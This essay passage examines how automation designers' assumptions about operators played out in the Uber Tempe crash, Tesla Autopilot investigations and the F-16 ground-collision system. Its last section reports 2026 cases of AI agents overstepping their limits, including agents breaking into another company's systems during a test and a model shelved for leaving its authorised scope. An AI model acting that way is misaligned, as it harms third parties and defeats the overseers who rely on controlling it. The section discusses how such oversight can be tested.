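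The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. It also cited research that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. The operator had already completed this route 73 times in automated mode. The research fits Dell'Acqua's account of recruiters who made less effort when they had a better AI.

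Investigators didn't examine the system's training objective, so blaming the crash on an objective that ignored the operator is an interpretation. A car that drove better might also have prevented the crash. Uber later changed how the system tracked objects and predicted pedestrians' movements, and in Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. A task-only objective would have given Uber a reason to make those changes, but not to check whether operators were watching the road.

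### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with automatic steering, which keeps the car in its lane. Drivers have to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. The other 467 fell into three groups:

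- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left its lane after the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on the frontal crashes. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Data showed how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

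Drivers who brake early usually avoid the crash and never appear in the sample, so these figures don't mean that 82% of Autopilot drivers would fail to brake in time. The drivers who crashed had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged. Tesla's checks were evidently a poor measure of whether somebody was watching the road.

The 111 accidental disengagements are the clearest example of a design that didn't fit its operators. Turning the wheel with enough force switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so a driver who didn't realise this could be travelling at speed in a car that nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

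The competing systems that NHTSA tested had a better design, in which the automatic steering paused while the driver steered and then resumed by itself. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much. It called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that took on so much of the driving.

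Warnings and handovers could also come very late. In an earlier analysis of 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, NHTSA found that, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. That is far too little time for a driver who wasn't already paying attention to take over, even one who could do so quickly in a test.

NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. This doesn't establish that Autopilot caused those crashes, or that driving with it is more dangerous than driving without it. Responsibility for a crash can also differ from what it first appears. After a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing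 the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### After the Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US vehicles with Autopilot for a software update. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and the update was supposed to improve the warnings and show more clearly which features were on. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another to assess whether the update was good enough. There had been 20 crashes in the four months since the update, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months*.

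NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the vehicles, almost 99%, had received Tesla's update by the end of 2025. It does not show whether drivers became more attentive. The 20 crashes also do not show that the update failed, because even an effective update would prevent only some crashes.

Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, which drivers must also supervise. Four crash reports prompted the investigation, which focused mainly on how the system performs in glare, fog and dust. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to a stage that often precedes a recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Regulators'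 concerns include whether Tesla's systems warn drivers adequately.

The summon feature lets an owner move a parked car by phone while watching it. Cars using it hit garage doors, gates and other parked cars, often early in a session, when the owner's view or awareness was limited. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because the incidents were infrequent and minor, with no reported injuries. People may supervise a car as badly in a car park as on a motorway, but crashes at low speed do much less damage.

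### Cases chosen because they failed

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but investigators don't study uneventful trips. A single fatal crash in those trips is a good reason to examine the design, though it is too little evidence to estimate how often operators fail to intervene.

Even hundreds of reported crashes don't give a reliable crash rate, because manufacturers don't learn about every crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives automatic data only about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Most of the competitors NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report crashes. Suppose two manufacturers' cars are equally safe and each have 1,000 crashes, but one manufacturer learns about 180 of them automatically while the other learns about 50 from customers. The first manufacturer's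 cars would appear 3.6 times as dangerous. NHTSA therefore considered how each crash happened rather than relying on crash counts alone.

Some of the evidence includes comparisons, but none isolates the effect of the designers' assumption about the operator. The two Lion Air flights had the same aircraft and the same fault, but different crews. Volvo's simulation replaced Uber's emergency response with another system's. NHTSA compared Autopilot's design with its competitors' designs, but did not compare their crash rates. Changes after an accident are also hard to evaluate, because companies usually make several at once. When Uber resumed testing, it had restored Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second delay, added a second operator and a device that monitored the driver's attention, and reduced the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. If those cars had fewer crashes, nobody could tell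 which change caused the improvement.

Hindsight can also distort these reports. Investigators know which of many alerts mattered and where the pedestrian was, so an operator's mistake can look more avoidable than it was at the time.

### A system designed to stay out of the pilot's way

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, takes a very different approach to the operator. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on something else, or unconscious after a hard turn. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could pull up safely, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

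Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would make their job harder, so they would probably switch it off. The system therefore waits until a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted.

By the early 2020s, the developers of the ground-collision avoidance system credited it with saving at least ten pilots. This record is a list of successes, so it has the opposite bias to an accident file. Nobody tested how many of these pilots an earlier, more intrusive system would have saved. But the saves are more convincing than most such claims, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed.

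Uber's engineers also wanted to avoid false alarms, and their system also waited. After the wait, the Air Force's system takes full control because the pilot may be unable to respond, whereas Uber's left the emergency to an operator whom its engineers assumed to be alert. But the Air Force had an easier problem. The ground doesn't move and its shape is on a map, so the system can wait until the last moment with little risk of a false alarm. A car has to predict where a pedestrian will walk, which is less certain.

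### AI agents that exceed their authority

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things that nobody had authorised. METR's August report examined one in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Unlike MCAS, these cases involve modern machine learning, but they are only indirect evidence about teamwork because they come from tests of the AI, not comparisons of how well people worked with it. The agents also ignored what their operators permitted, which is a different problem from developers failing to consider how operators will behave. An agent could have either problem without the other, for example by staying within its permissions but confusing its operator, or by being pleasant and helpful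 to work with but deleting a database.

If an employer can't trust an agent to stay within its authority, somebody has to watch it, perhaps for hours in which nothing goes wrong. The Tempe operator had this task, and so do drivers who use Autopilot. A developer who relies on human oversight to catch unauthorised actions should therefore test whether people notice them, including after a long period without any.
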